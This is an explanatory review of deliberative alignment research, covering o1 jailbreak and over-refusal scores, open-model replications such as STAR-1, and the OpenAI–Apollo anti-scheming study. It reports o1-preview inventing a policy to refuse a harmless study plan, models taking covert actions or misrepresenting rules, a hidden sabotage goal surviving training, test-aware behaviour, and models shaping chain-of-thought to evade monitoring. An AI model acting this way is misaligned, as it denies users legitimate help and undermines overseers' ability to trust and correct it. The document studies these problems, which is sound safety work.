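A model could get a perfect score on a jailbreak test by refusing every request. OpenAI therefore tested o1, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on both StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, and XSTest, which measures whether a model answers harmless questions. OpenAI reported that o1 had the best trade-off of the four, and that any model that matched it on one test did worse on the other.

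The o1 system card, from the same month, has exact figures for a wider range of tests, but only for OpenAI's own models. Each score below is the share of responses that passed.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder harmful prompts: safe answers | 0.713 | 0.934 | 0.92 |
| Toxic conversations from real users: safe answers | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.98 |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.94 |
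| Text with images: safe answers | 0.99 | not tested | 0.96 |
| Text with images: harmless requests answered | 0.48 | not tested | 0.96 |

On text alone, most of o1's advantage over GPT-4o was in handling harmful prompts. It failed on 8% of the harder set, compared with almost 29% for GPT-4o, while the two were within two points of each other on XSTest. With images, o1's advantage was in answering harmless requests. GPT-4o refused about half of them and o1 almost none, but o1 gave slightly more unsafe answers.

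o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so these scores can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. To find out, Guan and colleagues removed either the SFT or the RL part of the safety training. In the paper's introduction, which the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3* reprints in English, they reported that SFT gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about the rules, and that RL then refines this reasoning. The figures for o1-preview fit that account. Halstead and Westover say it had not been through the RL stage, yet it did slightly better than o1 on the harder prompts and on XSTest. If they are right, most of the gain on those two tests may not depend on that stage, although the two models could differ in other ways too.

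Guan and colleagues also varied test-time compute. Zvi noted that o1 did somewhat better with more of it, though with diminishing returns, as on other tasks.

They then tried requests in languages and encodings that the safety training had not covered. Barak expected reasoning to matter most in cases like these, and the paper reports strong generalization. But Zvi pointed out that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed for models that don't reason about their rules. He expected people to develop new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought, and said OpenAI was aware of the problem.

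Recalling rules from memory can also go wrong in a way that refusal scores may not capture. OpenAI checked about 100,000 o1-preview responses for deception, and the largest flagged group was 91 responses in which the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one published example, a user asked for a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model's chain of thought went from universities' warnings about AI to academic cheating, concluded that writing the plan would be "doping", and ended in a refusal. Such cases were rare, but the check was built to find deception and may have missed other misremembered rules.

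### Attempts to reproduce it on open models

OpenAI's safety specifications and training data are private, so other researchers have had to write their own. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of only 1,000 examples. They started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, each with a policy based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then gave each request and its category's policy to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, which wrote a chain of thought and an answer.

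GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept the 2,368 that got full marks on all three, then cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of categories and sources. They used these examples for SFT, without RL, on five smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training one with 8 billion parameters took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

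Safety scores on four tests rose by an average of 40 percentage points, and scores on five reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1. The table shows average scores for three of the models and the corresponding "instruct" models, which had ordinary safety training and no long chain of thought.

| Model | Safety, instruct version | Safety, reasoning version | Safety after STAR-1 | Reasoning before and after STAR-1 |
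|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81.6 | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 |

The 40-point gain is partly due to the low starting point. The reasoning versions were far less safe than the instruct versions, and most of the improvement only closed that gap. The three trained models scored 9 to 13 points higher than their instruct versions, which is still a good result for 1,000 examples. The advantage was largest where ordinary safety training was weakest. On a test of adversarial jailbreaks, for example, the 7B model scored 87.6 and its instruct version 57.2.

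Every request in STAR-1 is harmful, so training on it could teach a model to refuse too much. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports both this concern and the dataset's small size. It reports that about 1,000 safety examples were enough for strong results, and that adding just 100 harmless ones greatly reduced over-refusal while attacks still succeeded only 4% to 7% of the time.

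Other work suggests that Wang and colleagues got worse results by leaving out RL. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), training a model on STAR-1 with SFT lowered its score on the GPQA science questions from 49.2 to 47.5. With RL, the score was 49.7 and the model was also safer.

Training on STAR-1 is less reliable when a request is not openly harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a 7B model trained on it refused every harmful request stated outright, but not all of those whose purpose it had to infer from a long text. This is a weakness in the kind of case where reasoning is supposed to help, though the model was small and trained only with SFT.

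#### Unsafe behavior left over from the base model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used the 41,000 requests from which STAR-1 was selected. Seven reasoning models, the teachers, wrote chains of thought, and six ordinary language models, the students, learned from them through SFT and then, in some cases, RL. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. The smallest teacher seriously damaged general ability, with one 14B student's score falling by about half.

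The researchers then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a student's single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The student had learned the safe behavior but did not produce it consistently.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, they compared each student with its own base model, the version from before the safety training. The two models' internal states were more alike on unsafe answers than on safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang turned this into a rule for choosing among the eight answers:

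choose the answer r with the lowest cos(h_trained(r), h_base(r))

Here h is the list of numbers representing a model's internal state at the end of the answer, and the cosine is close to 1 when the two lists are similar. The rule reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three jailbreak tests, and by 22% to 48% in student models that had also been trained with RL. It also lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and about 11% on general knowledge.

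Pathmanathan and Huang concluded that the unsafe behavior survives from the base model. Their selection rule works, but its success doesn't fully establish that conclusion. Safety training pushes a model towards safe answers, so the safe answers would look least like the base model's even if the unsafe ones came from somewhere else.

OpenAI's set-up also differs in that its model starts out as a reasoning model and writes its own examples. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary language models were less suited to this kind of data and more likely to lose other abilities. Training on examples written by another model can also do harm by itself. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a small Qwen model's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size. Some of the problems in Pathmanathan and Huang's student models may therefore come from using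 a different model as the teacher.

#### Long rules or worked cases

Detailed rules may not be the best thing to teach a model. If an instructor asked for help with an assignment in which students attack a simple website that the instructor runs for the purpose, a model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that such decisions depend on context and that examples convey them better than rules do, much as courts rely on precedents as well as statutes.

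The researchers first put safety rules in the prompt without any training, using either a long set of rules or a short set with illustrative cases. They tested two Llama 3 models and Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, on harmful requests with and without two standard jailbreak attacks. The long rules cut the first attack's success rate from 84% to 56% for Deepthought but raised it from 44% to 78% for the smaller Llama model. They also made all three models less helpful on XSTest. The short rules with cases worked better than the long rules, with success rates of 48% for Deepthought and 72% for the smaller Llama model, though the Llama rate was still well above the 44% it had with no instructions.

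Next, they trained two of the models by SFT on 500 requests paired with different kinds of responses. The table shows how often the two attacks succeeded afterwards.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, first attack | Llama 3 8B, second attack | Deepthought-8B, first attack | Deepthought-8B, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Plain refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
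| Reasoning from long rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning from short rules and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Cases protected better than long rules in all four columns, though only slightly in one, and they reduced helpfulness less. Plain refusals gave the best protection in three columns, but models trained on them turned down many harmless requests.

These results suggest that a more detailed rulebook isn't always better, at least for small open models. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI's method as a whole, because the comparison used few examples and no RL, and only one of the two models was a reasoning model. Jin and colleagues used RL in their own method, CADA, and reported better safety with less over-refusal. However, CADA's reward depends partly on the quality of the reasoning, which OpenAI chose not to reward during RL.

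### Beyond rules about content

Zvi accepted that deliberative alignment works well for deciding which requests to answer, but he objected to relying on it as the main way of making advanced AI safe. He distinguished knowing the rules from following them as their authors would want, and compared the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. This is good advice if the person broadly shares the authors' idea of what is right and the manual expresses it well. A model with bad aims would only get better at pursuing them while technically obeying the rules. The method would prevent deception only to the extent that the rules forbid it.

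Guan and colleagues accepted part of this, writing in the paper's discussion section that a future model might reject the goals people set for it, or keep those goals but seek power and resources to achieve them. They called for more alignment research and did not present their method as a solution.

#### The anti-scheming study

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, tried deliberative alignment with rules that forbid deception. They wanted to study scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. As a measurable proxy, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

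The short specification prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report violations and treat doubtful cases as violations. If the model could not comply, it had to refuse and raise the problem openly. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to recall and apply these principles in a narrow set of situations that rewarded secret rule-breaking. They then tested whether the training carried over to other kinds of tasks and misbehavior, using 26 evaluations that other researchers had built separately. These evaluations covered more than 180 situations.

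| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Chains of thought that mention being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, which is the best evidence that deliberative alignment can teach something broader than which requests to refuse. The improvement was much smaller on a test based on conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. The rate of deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). OpenAI did not fully understand why, and warned that the two results use different methods and are not directly comparable.

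Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes several kinds of failure that remained. Some models took covert actions without considering the specification, while others discussed it and acted covertly anyway. Very occasionally, a model made up a principle or badly misrepresented a real one.

One experiment came close to testing Zvi's objection. The researchers gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging a later model, then applied the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but further probing still found cases of the model breaking the principles to pursue it. So the method worked better on a model with a bad goal than Zvi's argument would suggest, but it didn't reliably remove the goal. However, the researchers did not make the model try to resist the training. A model that recognised the training and pretended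 to comply might have kept more of its goal, and this is the case that worries Zvi most.

The effect also weakened slightly with later training. After further training on skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and it treated the principles a little more like suggestions.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is testing it. To check for this, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought. The model took covert actions more often when they removed remarks about being tested, and less often when they added such remarks.

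The figures in the table give a rough limit on how much of the improvement could come from the models recognising tests. If every response in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, that would account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which its rate of covert responses fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. Most of o3's improvement must therefore have another cause, unless the model often recognised tests without writing that down, which reading its chain of thought can't rule out.

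Models can also become more aware of tests without anti-scheming training. During an experimental RL run with no safety training, the share of responses mentioning a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Apollo Research concluded that anti-scheming training, as studied, was not sufficient for future models.

Most of this analysis depended on reading the models' reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected. A chain of thought that cites the right rule is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the rule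 determined the answer.

OpenAI's own research supports this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and fourteen co-authors (2026) found that RL and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. Deliberative alignment uses both, but the finding is about such training in general.

### Whether OpenAI still uses the method

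A non-exhaustive search found no dated use of deliberative alignment by OpenAI more recent than the anti-scheming study, and it did not confirm whether OpenAI applies the method to its 2026 models.

OpenAI has changed other parts of its safety training since o3. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), o3 had refusal training, while GPT-5 Thinking had "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the output is safe. OpenAI may still use deliberative alignment, because a safety specification can require a safe partial answer as easily as a refusal.

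OpenAI has also tried rewarding good character traits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and made these 5% of a model's RL data. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 separate alignment tests and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Training on health data alone also improved behavior in unrelated areas, including deception. Rewarding traits is closer to what Zvi wanted than training a model to recite rules, but Jagadeesh and colleagues compared it with ordinary RL, so it is unclear whether it works better than deliberative alignment.
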